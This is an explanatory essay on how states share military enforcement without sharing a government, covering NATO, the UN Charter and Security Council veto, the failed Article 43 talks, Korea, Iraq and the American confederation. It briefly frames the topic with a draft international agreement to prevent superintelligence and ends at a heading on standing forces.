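# Shared military enforcement without shared government: alliances, international bodies and the control of AI

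## What does it mean to share enforcement but not government?

Commanders in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance of North American and European states founded in 1949, can direct troops from many countries but cannot make any country send them. Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary". One government could meet this obligation by sending an armoured division and another by sending a field hospital. Under Article 11, each member carries out the treaty through its own constitutional processes, so a parliament whose approval is required for deployments keeps that power.

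States have made many agreements to use or threaten force together while each keeps its own government, its own army and some right to refuse. How much they hand over varies greatly between agreements, and the word "enforcement" hides most of that variation.

Advanced AI has revived the question because a system built in one country could endanger all the others, whichever treaties that country had signed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Under the draft, signatories could, as a last resort, use cyber or military attacks to stop any state, even one that never signed, from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks). An international council would review the attacks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation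 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

### The basic terms

Sovereignty is a state's final say over its own territory, laws and armed forces. A government exercises it when deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors, even if it lets them in. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, whose founding treaty, the Charter, lists the "sovereign equality" of its members first among its principles.

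Political authority is the recognised right to make decisions that bind the members of a community, including those who disagree. If a parliament passes a tax increase by one vote, the citizens who opposed it still owe the money. An occupying army might have the power to collect the same money from the same people, but it has political authority only if they recognise its right to do so.

Enforcement means using sanctions or force to make an actor comply with a rule or to stop a violation. The UN Charter provides for both sanctions and force. Under Article 41, the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, can call on members to cut off trade, rail, sea and air links, and diplomatic relations with a state. If the Council thinks these measures would be inadequate, Article 42 allows blockades and other operations by air, sea or land.

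Military enforcement does not require political authority over the target. A group of states can blockade a country whose people don't accept that those states have any right to govern them. This is why states can share enforcement without sharing a government. For the same reason, the country under blockade may see little difference between enforcement and plain coercion.

Cohen and Mihalka (2001), in *Cooperative Security*, distinguish two kinds of promise that commit states to fight for one another, according to whether the threat comes from outside or inside the group. In collective defence, allies promise to help one another against outside attack, as in NATO's Article 5. In collective security, all the members promise to act against any member that breaks the peace, as the members of the League of Nations did after the First World War.

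The difference matters because allies under a collective defence treaty can usually name the likely enemy, which is outside the alliance, while under collective security the offender is a member and may have a vote. In the Security Council it may also have a veto. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can block enforcement against itself.

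Military alliances continued after the Second World War, although The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes collective security as the concept that replaced them. That description is fair as an account of what the UN's founders hoped for, but they also preserved a right of "collective self-defence" in Article 51 of the Charter, and NATO's members cite that article in their own treaty. An organisation can also make more than one kind of promise. NATO began as a defensive alliance, but in Cohen and Mihalka's volume its interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo count as collective security.

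A supranational body is an institution whose decisions bind member states without every state having to agree to each one. The classic case is the High Authority, which six West European states set up in 1951 for their coal and steel industries. The *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* gave it nine members, chosen for their general competence, and also created a court of justice.

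A body can be supranational for some of its members but not for others. UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council is supranational for most states, which it can bind by a vote in which they had no part. It is not supranational for its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), since each can veto any substantive decision. White's *The Position of the European Security Architecture within the International Legal Order* quotes the lawyer J. L. Brierly, who complained in 1946 that the Charter had "extended the sovereignty of the Great Powers" instead of limiting sovereignty.

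### Six powers inside enforcement

Enforcement between states can be divided into six powers: making the rule, finding that an actor has violated it, deciding to use force, supplying the forces, commanding them, and reviewing what they did. In a well-run country these can look like a single act, as when someone breaks the law and the police come, but between states different institutions can hold each power.

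States normally make the rule by treaty, and a treaty normally covers only the states that accept it. But Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the organisation to ensure that non-members also follow its principles, as far as is necessary for international peace. The idea of enforcing a rule on a state that never agreed to it is therefore at least as old as the Charter.

Finding a violation can be more technical or more political, depending on who does it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep their material out of weapons. Under its Statute, inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to a Board of Governors drawn from member states, and the Board judges whether a violation has occurred. The Security Council has no such procedure. Its fifteen member governments determine under Article 39 whether a threat to the peace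 exists and then choose the response themselves. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the Council's criteria vary from case to case, which makes it very hard to predict what will trigger action.

Iran's nuclear programme shows how different bodies can hold these powers. The rules come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran ratified in 1970, and an inspection agreement it concluded with the IAEA in 1974 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026). The IAEA's Board judges whether Iran has complied. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send its resolutions on Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Council decides whether to enforce them, and Russia and China, two of the three states that voted against the referral, hold vetoes there. Even if the Council had agreed to use force, it would still have needed governments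 willing to send troops.

The table compares five arrangements on the six powers. The European Defence Community was a plan by six West European states to merge their armies. They signed the treaty in 1952, but it never took effect. The Commissariat was to be the Community's executive. The last column is a federal state, where the members do share a government.

| Power | UN Security Council | NATO | European Defence Community (planned) | International Atomic Energy Agency | Federal state |
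|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | Charter and binding Council decisions | Treaty among the allies | Treaty and binding Commissariat decisions | Statute and agreements with states | Federal legislature |
| Finding a violation | The Council | Allies, consulting in their council | Common court, in disputes between members | Board, on inspectors' reports | Federal courts |
| Deciding to use force | The Council, subject to five vetoes | Each ally for itself | Treaty duty to aid any member attacked | No power; reports to the Security Council | Federal government |
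| Supplying the forces | Members, by special agreement | Members, as each sees fit | Members' contingents, merged into one force | None | Federal army and police |
| Commanding them | Left for later agreement | NATO commander, over troops that allies lend | NATO commander in wartime | None | Federal government |
| Reviewing what they did | No outside court | Each ally's own institutions | Common court | No force to review | Federal courts and legislature |

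The Security Council and NATO are almost opposites in what their members share. UN members have pooled the decision to use force but kept their own forces, while NATO allies have pooled much of the command but each still decides whether to use force. Enforcement can therefore stall at the UN because no member supplies troops for a resolution, and at NATO because no ally assigns forces to a fully staffed headquarters. The IAEA's members have pooled little beyond the finding of non-compliance, and its Statute requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

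The planned European army would have come closest to the federal column. But in the English text, the US Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), the ministers representing the member states could issue directives to the Commissariat only by unanimous vote, so any one government could block a directive it disliked. A province that loses a vote in a federation has no comparable power to block the result, and it usually has no army of its own to withhold.

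States have been slowest to pool the power of review. White points out that the Security Council does not answer for its enforcement decisions to the UN's membership or to the International Court of Justice, the UN's own court. The planned European Defence Community would have had much stricter review. Its court would have heard appeals against decisions of the Commissariat and the ministers, on grounds including abuse of power, though an appeal would not automatically have suspended the decision.

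Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, argued in 1944 that an international organisation's forces should move only "in execution of the decision of a court", and never on the order of a political body. As White reports the reasoning, states must stop being judges in their own cause, and the guarantees against abuse of the organisation's power must grow stronger as that power becomes more effective. The Charter instead gave the decision to a political council. Brierly concluded two years later that the insistence on a body with the power to decide had produced one that could "neither decide nor act".

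Kelsen's worry about abuse seems right, and a veto does not prevent abuse by the state that holds it. But the proposal changes who decides on an intervention without changing who supplies the forces. A court that ordered an intervention would depend on the same national armies as the Security Council does, and the governments that control those armies could ignore its judgment about as easily as they can ignore a resolution.

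### Command, the decision to fight, and the right to leave

When people say that a country has "handed its army over" to an international body, they may mean that it has delegated command, delegated the decision to fight, or given up the right to leave. A government can do any one of these without the others.

Delegating command is the mildest form of shared enforcement. A government lets a foreign general direct troops it has chosen to send, but it still decides how many go and can bring them home. NATO's members do this routinely, and they give up much less sovereignty than it might seem.

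A government that delegates the decision to fight accepts in advance that someone else may commit it to a war. UN members came close to this on paper. Article 25 of the Charter binds them to the Security Council's decisions, and Article 48 lets the Council determine whether all members or only some must carry them out. But other articles leave much of the choice to governments. Under Article 43, members provide troops only through special agreements, which each state ratifies by its own constitutional processes. Under Article 44, before the Council calls on a member without a Council seat for troops, it must invite that member to join in the decisions about using them.

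The wording of a defence treaty can shift this decision without any new institution. NATO members owe an attacked ally the action that each "deems necessary". Members of the planned European Defence Community would have owed "all military and other aid and assistance in their power". Under that stronger wording, a government with troops to spare could hardly have sent only a field hospital. The wording alone would therefore have taken much of the decision away from national governments.

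The right to leave determines how long any of these concessions lasts. A NATO member can leave on one year's notice, now that the treaty's first twenty years have passed. The US Senate's text of the European treaty has a term of fifty years. The UN Charter has an article on expelling a member that persistently violates its principles, but none on withdrawal. A government that can leave in a year can in effect take back any command or decision-making power it has delegated, and the other members plan with that in mind.

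Easy exit is more of a problem when an arrangement is meant to contain a dangerous technology, because a state might join, accept the help on offer, and leave with what it had learned. The IAEA's Statute deals with part of this problem. Members have been able to withdraw by written notice since the Statute had been in force for five years, but a state that withdraws is still bound by its contracts for agency projects, including its promise not to use the agency's assistance for any military purpose.

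## Can rules be enforced against states without a government above them?

A government that can withhold its troops, or leave an agreement at a year's notice, is hard to hold to a rule it has come to dislike. There is an old argument that nobody can hold it to the rule without first setting up a government over it:

1. States, like people, break rules when it suits them, unless they expect a penalty.
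2. A state that expects others to break a rule has a reason to break it too, even if it would have preferred that everyone comply.
3. So a lasting agreement among states needs someone who can impose penalties.
4. Using force against a whole state means war, which the target might win and which hurts people who did nothing wrong.
5. The penalties should therefore fall on individuals, through courts and police.
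6. A body with courts and police that reach the citizens of many states is a government.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the first three steps in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a common power, whoever keeps a bargain first cannot be sure the other side will keep it afterwards, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to undo the bargain. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote, and his remedy was a sovereign whom everyone had cause to fear.

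Hobbes's argument for a sovereign was about individuals. He saw that kings face one another armed, with no one above them, but he did not call for a sovereign over kings. He thought anarchy among states was much less miserable than anarchy among individuals, because subjects could still work and trade behind a defended frontier. He also considered leagues between states lawful, and profitable for as long as they lasted. Americans who had just spent several years in a league later extended his argument to states.

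### What the American states did with their obligations

The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, joined thirteen American states under a Congress that could not tax anyone. Instead, Congress assigned each state a share of the taxes and troops it needed, called a requisition. The state governments could meet these obligations however they wished, as Besharov (2001) explains in a review of Keith Dougherty's book *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*.

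The American states often didn't pay what Congress asked of them. They paid roughly half in 1781 and 1782, while the country was at war, according to Financial History (2017). New Jersey once voted outright to refuse. When Congress sent a delegation to protest, the state withdrew its refusal but passed no act to pay, as James Madison of Virginia reminded New Jersey's delegates at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 (Madison's notes for Tuesday, June 19).

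Non-payment by some states led others to stop paying. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty 2009) quotes the Connecticut delegate Oliver Ellsworth, who complained that some states had paid nothing since the war and that others had stopped paying once they saw "that they were left to bear the whole burden". *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2009) opens with a remark by Edmund Randolph, Virginia's governor, that every state had used the "probable delinquency" of the others as its pretext for not paying.

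Madison's *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, written a few weeks before the Convention in 1787, gave three reasons why this would keep happening. Any general measure burdens some states more than others. Each state's politicians exaggerate the burden on their own state and suspect unfairness even where there is none. And distrust can stop every state from complying even when compliance is "the latent disposition of all". This last reason is Hobbes's point about bargains, and it doesn't require anyone to be selfish. Madison concluded that the Articles had the form of a constitution but were really a treaty among independent states.

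Another explanation is that the states were broke. Coin was scarce, many people paid their taxes in goods, and families had lost labourers to the army. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, tested this explanation on an armed uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786 and 1787, when the states had perhaps their clearest common interest. They found that the states had enough resources to fund a national army against the uprising but still held back. This is evidence against poverty as the whole explanation, though it covers only one crisis in the decade.

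A compliance rate of one half counts partly against both sides. It was too low to run a war on, but much higher than one would expect if states obeyed only under threat, since Congress could not threaten them. Madison suggested that danger from the enemy had partly taken the place of a penalty. A Mercatus Center article, *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, accepts that Congress struggled to raise money but argues that this was a benefit of the system. If the members of a league fear its central body more than they fear each other, they may well want one that can only request contributions.

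### Coercing a state and punishing a person

The obvious fix was to let Congress use force against states that didn't pay, and the Virginia Plan, which Randolph brought to the Convention, contained such a clause. Madison asked his colleagues to set it aside. He said that force against a state "would look more like a declaration of war than an ...", and that the state under attack would probably consider every earlier agreement dissolved (Madison's notes for Thursday, May 31). The delegates agreed without dissent to postpone the clause.

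George Mason, also of Virginia, had made the moral argument the day before. He said that a state cannot be punished collectively, but that a government operating directly on individuals can punish "those only whose guilt required it" (Madison's notes for Wednesday, May 30). A blockade cuts off food to people who voted against the offending policy as well as those who voted for it, whereas a court can fine just the official who refused to hand over the money.

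Alexander Hamilton turned this into a general theory in newspaper essays defending the new Constitution. In *The Federalist 15* he distinguished the coercion of the magistracy, which works only on persons, from the coercion of arms, the only kind available against a state. *The Federalist 16* (1787) describes what happens when a league relies on arms. States that have broken the same rule will band together. A large offender will win over some of its neighbours or, failing that, look for help abroad, where governments are usually glad to see a rival league quarrel. Hamilton thought the first such war would probably end the union.

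Hamilton called war between members the "violent death" of a confederacy, but he thought it more likely to die because its members stopped complying. Complying states seldom want to fight non-complying ones, and it is easier to join them, so that "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". He argued that states would also struggle to decide when force is justified, because a state that refuses to pay can always claim it is unable to. The union couldn't afford an army large enough to force states to comply, and if it somehow raised one, the result would be a military despotism.

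William Paterson of New Jersey, whose rival plan kept Congress and its equal votes for each state, told the Convention in reply that the success of coercion depends on "the quantum of power collected", whether that power comes from states or from individuals (Madison's notes for June 16). On this view, a strong enough league could enforce its rules and a weak government could not, so an institution's form matters less than its strength. Randolph answered that coercing states was impracticable and cruel, and that it would train soldiers "for the service of ambition" by accustoming them to shedding their fellow citizens' blood.

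Three days later Madison gave what seems to me the better reply to Paterson, because it addresses which states the collected power would be used against.

Madison argued that the large states would be impregnable, so the coercion in Paterson's plan could be used only against the small states that favoured it. He pointed to the old German Empire, whose penalties could trap the weak but were "the sport of the strong" (Madison's notes for June 19). Paterson was right that strength decides whether coercion works, but in a league the members who would have to be coerced hold most of the strength.

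Hamilton also answered the objection that a rebellious state could obstruct a national government just as it had obstructed Congress. He replied that under the Articles a state could defeat a measure by doing nothing, and could pass off its neglect as a temporary difficulty. If national courts and officers act directly on citizens, the state has to obstruct them openly, against its own judges and perhaps its own people.

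Later American history partly supports this. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. It had to do so publicly, no other state joined it, and the crisis ended after Congress authorised force and lowered the tariff. In 1861, however, eleven states fought the rest in a war far bloodier than anything under the Articles. Hamilton had rightly conceded that no form of government can always prevent feuds that spread through a whole nation. Enforcing law directly on individuals therefore makes war between members less likely but does not rule it out.

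Enforcing rules against individuals or companies doesn't always take a full government either. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community could fine companies, and the member states' legal systems collected the fines because national officials were willing to carry out its decisions. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, depends on governments to make arrests and often waits years for a suspect whose government won't cooperate. Punishing individuals may therefore still raise the question of whether to coerce states, because someone has to decide what to do about a state that shelters a suspect.

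### Peace without a common government

Immanuel Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), proposed a federation of free states that would renounce war with one another without submitting to common coercive laws. Kant granted that, in principle, states should leave their lawless condition as individuals do, by forming a state of states. But he thought existing states would not accept one, and he feared that a single universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. The federation was a second-best option that might grow over time. Kant expected it to hold partly because citizens bear the burdens of war and will be slow to start one if their government needs their consent.

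Kant changes Hobbes's question more than he answers it. He claims that the right kind of states will seldom need to be forced to comply, but his federation has no way to force an unwilling member, and he admitted that war could always break out again.

*Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), by the political scientist Karl Deutsch and colleagues, examines historical cases of security communities, groups of people with real assurance that their members will settle disputes without fighting. "Amalgamated" communities share one government, while the states in "pluralistic" ones stay separate, as Norway and Sweden have since 1905 and as the United States and Canada do. Deutsch's group found that pluralistic communities were easier to create and to keep, since members of an amalgamated community can also fight over who controls the common government. Pluralistic communities still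 needed compatible political values, governments able to respond to one another's needs without violence, and some ability to predict one another's behaviour.

So states can stop expecting war even when they have no shared force, which contradicts the more sweeping versions of the Hobbesian argument. It is less clear how widely this finding applies. Deutsch's communities grew among neighbours who already had a lot in common, and the rule they kept was not to fight each other. An essay on collective security in the reference work American Foreign Relations argues more generally that states united enough to agree on what counts as aggression hardly need a system for suppressing it.

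The same essay argues that collective security seems to require an army the organisation can use without asking its members, and that a United Nations with such an army "would already be a world government". The second claim is too hasty, because an army with no courts, taxes or legislature behind it could attack states without being able to govern anyone. That would be closer to the arrangement Hamilton feared than to the government he wanted.

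In "The Philadelphian System" (1995), the American political theorist Daniel Deudney describes the American union before the Civil War as a middle form between anarchy and a government with a monopoly of force. The states kept their own militias, the national army stayed small, and each level of government could check the other. When farmers in western Pennsylvania resisted a federal whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington marched against them with about 13,000 militiamen from four states. The union relied largely on its members' forces to enforce federal law on individuals.

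Deudney's case shows that a union can enforce law for decades without disarming its member states. It doesn't show that a union can do so without a government, because the United States had a Congress that could tax and courts that could try people. The arrangement also ended in civil war once the states divided into two blocs over slavery, each afraid of living under the other's control.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the Hobbesian conclusion from another direction in "The Illusion of World Government" (1949). He argued that even if peace did require a world government, people could not create one by signing a constitution, because a government's authority rests mainly on a community that already exists. Police can restrain a few lawbreakers in a society that mostly holds together, but not unite one whose large parts distrust each other. Niebuhr noted that the American states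 had fought a war together before they wrote their Constitution. Advocates of world government can answer that institutions also build communities over time, and Niebuhr allowed that they help a little, so the disagreement is over how much community must exist before the government is created.

### Who pays to stop a violation

Even if states agree on a rule and on who has broken it, someone still has to bear the burden of enforcing it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) treats the security an alliance provides as a public good, meaning that members enjoy it whether or not they have paid for it.

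Suppose five states face a violation that costs 10 to stop. Stopping it is worth 3 to each state, or 15 in all, so as a group they should stop it. The table shows the result for different numbers of paying states, assuming those states stop the violation.

| States sharing the cost | Each pays | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | none in this group |
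| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 3 |

No state will act alone, since it would lose 7. If all five share the cost, each gains 1. But any one of them would do better by dropping out while the other four carry on, because it would then gain 3 without contributing. If two drop out, the remaining three would lose by continuing and should give up. Only one of the five can free-ride without ending the effort, so the states can easily fail to act while each waits for the others to commit, which was Ellsworth's complaint.

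If one of the five gains 12 instead of 3, it will pay the whole 10 and come out 2 ahead, while the other four pay nothing and gain 3 each. The state that benefits most from enforcement therefore ends up with the smallest net gain. It could threaten to do nothing unless the others contribute, but they can see that it would be giving up its own gain of 2. Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO's budgets in the 1960s, where the larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

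A state that pays for enforcement also chooses which violations to stop. A violation might harm each of the four small states by 3 and leave the strong one untouched. Stopping it would be worth 12 to the small states together and would cost 10, but the strong state would have no reason to act, and the small states could manage it only if all four paid. If the strong state is itself the offender, the cost of stopping it might rise to 30, far more than the 12 the others would gain. Rules are then enforced when it suits the strong state, and not against the strong state itself. A leader in that position may eventually start charging for protection, as Athens did with its allies in the fifth century BC.

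Real cases are more complicated. Governments don't know how much other governments gain, and have good reason to understate their own gains. They also get private benefits from taking part, such as prestige, military experience or a say in the settlement, and these can bring in states that a simple calculation of shared gains would leave out. States also deal with each other repeatedly, so a government that free rides this year may find its neighbours unhelpful next year. This gives it some reason to contribute even without a government above it.

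### When a common enforcer is worth the price

*Choosing anarchy* (Kim and Wolford 2014) models a group of states choosing how to enforce their agreements. Under anarchy, the states punish violations themselves, which is inefficient. Under external enforcement, they accept an initial burden and delegate punishment to a third party. In the model, states choose the third party when they deal with each other often, the burden of integration is small, and violations are hard to predict. If any of these conditions fails, they stay with anarchy.

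The first two conditions come down to whether the savings from shared enforcement cover its fixed costs. If a common court and police force cost 100 to set up and save 1 on every dealing between the members, they are worth having after a hundred dealings. The role of prediction is less obvious. Presumably a state that can predict where a violation will come from can prepare its own response, while one that can't would have to be ready everywhere, so it is better off with a standing enforcer.

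The result partly supports each side. Kim and Wolford equate external enforcement with establishing a government, as Hamilton did. But in their model anarchy is often the sensible choice, and states that refuse a common enforcer may have judged that its burdens outweigh its benefits. Whether limiting the enforcer to a single rule would reduce those burdens enough to change that judgment is a separate question, and a very important one for any body meant to control one technology.

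Many international lawyers would say that the discussion so far puts too much weight on force. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states mostly keep their treaties, and that when they don't, the usual causes are vague wording or a lack of means, which advice and assistance can fix better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that compliance may be high only because states sign treaties that demand little of them. They call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state usually gains by cheating while others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

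Imperfect detection makes this worse. If cheating gains a state 1 unit of benefit and the others are certain to notice, any penalty above 1 unit will deter it. If cheating gains 8 units and the others notice only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 16. Heavier penalties are generally harder to impose, which brings back the problem of who bears the burden. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 for atomic energy accordingly called for punishments that no veto could block.

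Downs and colleagues' argument weakens the evidence from compliance rates, because a good record on easy rules is little evidence that states would comply with hard ones. But the argument doesn't prove that deep agreements without strong enforcement must fail. States might keep such an agreement because each of them fears what would follow if it collapsed.

### What would count as evidence

If Hamilton and Madison are right, leagues will seldom use force against their own members. When they do, the target will usually be weak, and trying to coerce a strong member will split the league or start a war. Rules will hold reliably only where common institutions can enforce them directly on individuals. A league that forced one of its strongest members to comply, and survived, would be serious evidence against this view.

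Olson and Zeckhauser's model implies that enforcement happens mainly when one state benefits enough to pay for most of it, and that smaller states contribute less than their share. Long operations in which many states of similar size split the cost evenly would be evidence against the model.

Kant and Deutsch would expect separate states with compatible institutions to stay at peace for generations without a common police force. Niebuhr would expect an international force to go unused or be resisted if it is set up before states form such a community. If hostile states accepted a common enforcer and came to trust one another afterwards, that would be evidence against these views.

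The key test for Downs and colleagues is agreements that require governments to give up something they badly want. If they are right, such agreements should break down without credible penalties, or turn out to have required little. If Deudney is right, his middle form should last as long as no member or bloc can dominate the rest, so a union of armed states that fell apart while power was still evenly spread would be evidence against him.

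## Why does the United Nations have no army of its own?

The United Nations has no army because the Security Council's five permanent members could not agree, between 1946 and 1948, on the troops they had promised it. Under the original plan, governments would have kept their own soldiers and lent them when the Council called for them, so even that plan would not have created a UN army in the ordinary sense. Since then, states that wanted the Council's backing for a war have had to find the troops and the commander themselves.

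### What the Charter planned

Article 16 of the League of Nations' Covenant required members to impose immediate economic sanctions on any member that went to war in breach of its promises, but the League's Council could only recommend what troops each member should send. The UN's founders wanted a council that could decide on military action and use forces that members had already promised to it.

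Suppose one state invades its neighbour. Under the United Nations Charter, the founders expected the response to run roughly like this:

1. The Security Council determines under Article 39 that a breach of the peace has occurred. It can call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, under Article 40.
2. It orders sanctions under Article 41, unless it thinks they would be inadequate.
3. It decides on military action under Article 42.
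4. It calls up the forces and rights of passage that members have promised in their agreements under Article 43. These agreements set the number and type of troops, how ready they must be and roughly where they wait. Under Article 45, members also hold air force units ready for urgent joint action.
5. The Military Staff Committee, which consists of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, gives the forces strategic direction under Article 47.

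The Council's decisions in this sequence need nine of fifteen votes. Article 27 also requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has never treated an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971. A permanent member that dislikes an operation can therefore let it go ahead by abstaining, without endorsing it. The ten elected members also have some blocking power, since the five permanent members need four of their votes to reach nine.

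Smaller states tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The American senator Tom Connally ripped up a copy of the draft Charter as he told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. The main argument for the veto was that enforcing a decision against a great power would mean another world war. Madison had objected to Paterson's plan because a league can coerce only its weak members. The UN's founders more or less accepted this and used the veto to exempt the strong members from enforcement.

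Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" when a UN member suffers an armed attack. The right lasts "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security", so it continues if the Council never acts. States must immediately report to the Council any measures they take in self-defence.

Latin American governments had pushed for this article. They had signed a declaration on mutual defence a few months earlier, and Article 53 bars regional groups from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, which any permanent member could veto.

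Article 51 allows self-defence until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A permanent member can veto those measures, so a war under Article 51 can continue for as long as the defenders choose. The defenders also decide for themselves, at least at first, whether an armed attack has occurred. This is why NATO can defend a member without a Council vote. But Article 51 gives no basis for using force against a state that has broken some other rule and attacked nobody, although many lawyers would extend it to cover an imminent attack.

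### The talks of 1946 to 1948

In February 1946 the Council asked the Military Staff Committee to study how Article 43 should work. The Committee replied in April 1947 with forty-one draft articles. Its five delegations had agreed on twenty-five of them, including that the permanent members would supply most of the force at first and that each contingent would remain under its own country's discipline. They had not agreed on the other sixteen, which covered most of the hard questions.

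| Question | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole force | About 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft | About 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft |
| Each permanent member's share | Equal in size and make-up, unless the Council allows an exception | Comparable overall, with different mixes of land, sea and air forces |
| Where the forces wait | Inside their own country's borders and waters | Also at bases abroad that the country has a right to use |
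| Withdrawal after an operation | Within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decides otherwise | As soon as possible, on a timetable the Council sets |

Britain, France and China mostly sided with the United States, though not on size, where the British figures were close to the Soviet ones.

Strict equality would have limited each permanent member's contribution to what the weakest could supply. If one member could spare only two divisions, the five together could supply only ten. The Soviet Union and China had no aircraft carriers, so the force would have had none unless the Council voted for an exception. The Soviet worry was also reasonable. If each state had supplied what it had most of, the Americans would have provided much of the air and sea power, and the force could hardly have gone anywhere without American support.

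The dispute over bases arose because the United States and Britain had bases around the world, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and most of its strength was in its land army. Stationing UN-pledged forces at American and British bases would have given those bases a new justification.

The withdrawal clause determined what a veto would do. In the Soviet version, troops had to leave unless the Council voted to keep them, so Moscow could have sent Western troops home by vetoing an extension. In the American version, the Council had to agree on a timetable for withdrawal, so Washington could have kept its troops in place by vetoing one. The same problem arose again in 1990.

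By the summer of 1948 the Committee had told the Council that it could get no further. No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The Committee still meets every two weeks but has very little to do.

The Cold War is the usual explanation for the talks' failure, and it is largely right. The talks ran alongside the quarrels over Greece, Germany and atomic weapons, and by the time they ended Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin. But the veto also meant that each side had little to gain from a UN force. The Council could never have sent it against a permanent member, so it could not have protected the United States and the Soviet Union from each other. Each side also had something to lose, because the force could have put a rival's troops into a third country with the UN's approval.

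### Korea in 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council because the Nationalist government still held China's seat, so he was not there to cast a veto. The Council had no promised troops to call up. On 27 June it recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack, and on 7 July it recommended that they place their forces under a unified command led by the United States. It asked the United States to name the commander and allowed the force to fly the UN flag.

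The Security Council had less control over the force that fought in Korea than the UN flag suggested. Its resolution of 27 June 1950 recommended that members help South Korea but did not oblige them to, and President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces into action hours before the vote. Sixteen states eventually sent combat troops, though most of the soldiers were South Korean or American. General Douglas MacArthur commanded them and took orders from Washington, which passed reports on to the Council. The Council had no part in Truman's decision to dismiss MacArthur in April 1951.

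The Soviet delegate returned in August 1950, and after that the Council could neither direct the war nor end it. The United States and its allies turned to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. In October the Assembly recommended steps to secure stability "throughout Korea", which Washington treated as approval for an advance into the North. In November it adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it recommend collective action, including force, when a veto has blocked the Council. But the Assembly can't order members to fight, so the resolution got around the veto but didn't give the United Nations an army.

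The fighting stopped in July 1953, when the military commanders signed an armistice that their governments had accepted. In practice the United States, unlike the Council, could have stopped its side's war at any point. The command still exists. In 1994 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told North Korea that dissolving it was a matter for the United States and not for any UN body, because the Council had only recommended its creation.

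### Iraq in 1990 and the problem of stopping

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the permanent members could work together. On 29 November the Council adopted Resolution 678 by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. It authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. Margaret Thatcher, who had just left office as British prime minister, had argued that Article 51 was already a sufficient basis for war because Kuwait had asked for help.

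Resolution 678 became the model for the authorised coalition, a group of willing states that uses force with an international body's permission but under its own command. The Council left the coalition's governments to decide whether to use force, and there was no UN commander. General Norman Schwarzkopf led the American forces and directed the British and French in the ground war, while a Saudi general, Prince Khalid bin Sultan, led the Arab contingents. President George H. W. Bush halted the offensive on 28 February 1991, after a hundred hours of ground fighting, and the Council set formal ceasefire terms in April, including weapons inspections.

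The Council had set Iraq a deadline but put no time limit on the coalition's permission to use force. Cancelling that permission would have taken a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council" (1993). A permanent member that gets an authorisation passed can keep it in force, even if the other fourteen members later want to end it.

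In 2003 the United States and Britain could not get a new resolution for invading Iraq, so they argued that Iraq's breaches of the ceasefire terms had revived the permission the Security Council gave in Resolution 678 in 1990. Many governments and most international lawyers rejected the argument. The Council's other members could not settle the question by repealing the resolution, because either state could veto the repeal.

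Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto ending an authorisation that has no expiry date, or renewing one that does, so a single state can prolong an operation that most members want to end or end one that most want to continue. The second risk is usually easier to accept when the worry is abuse, and the Council has put end dates on most of its later authorisations. But an end date gives the target a reason to hold out, and it would be a bad fit for a threat that might return as soon as the troops left.

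### Plans for a standing force

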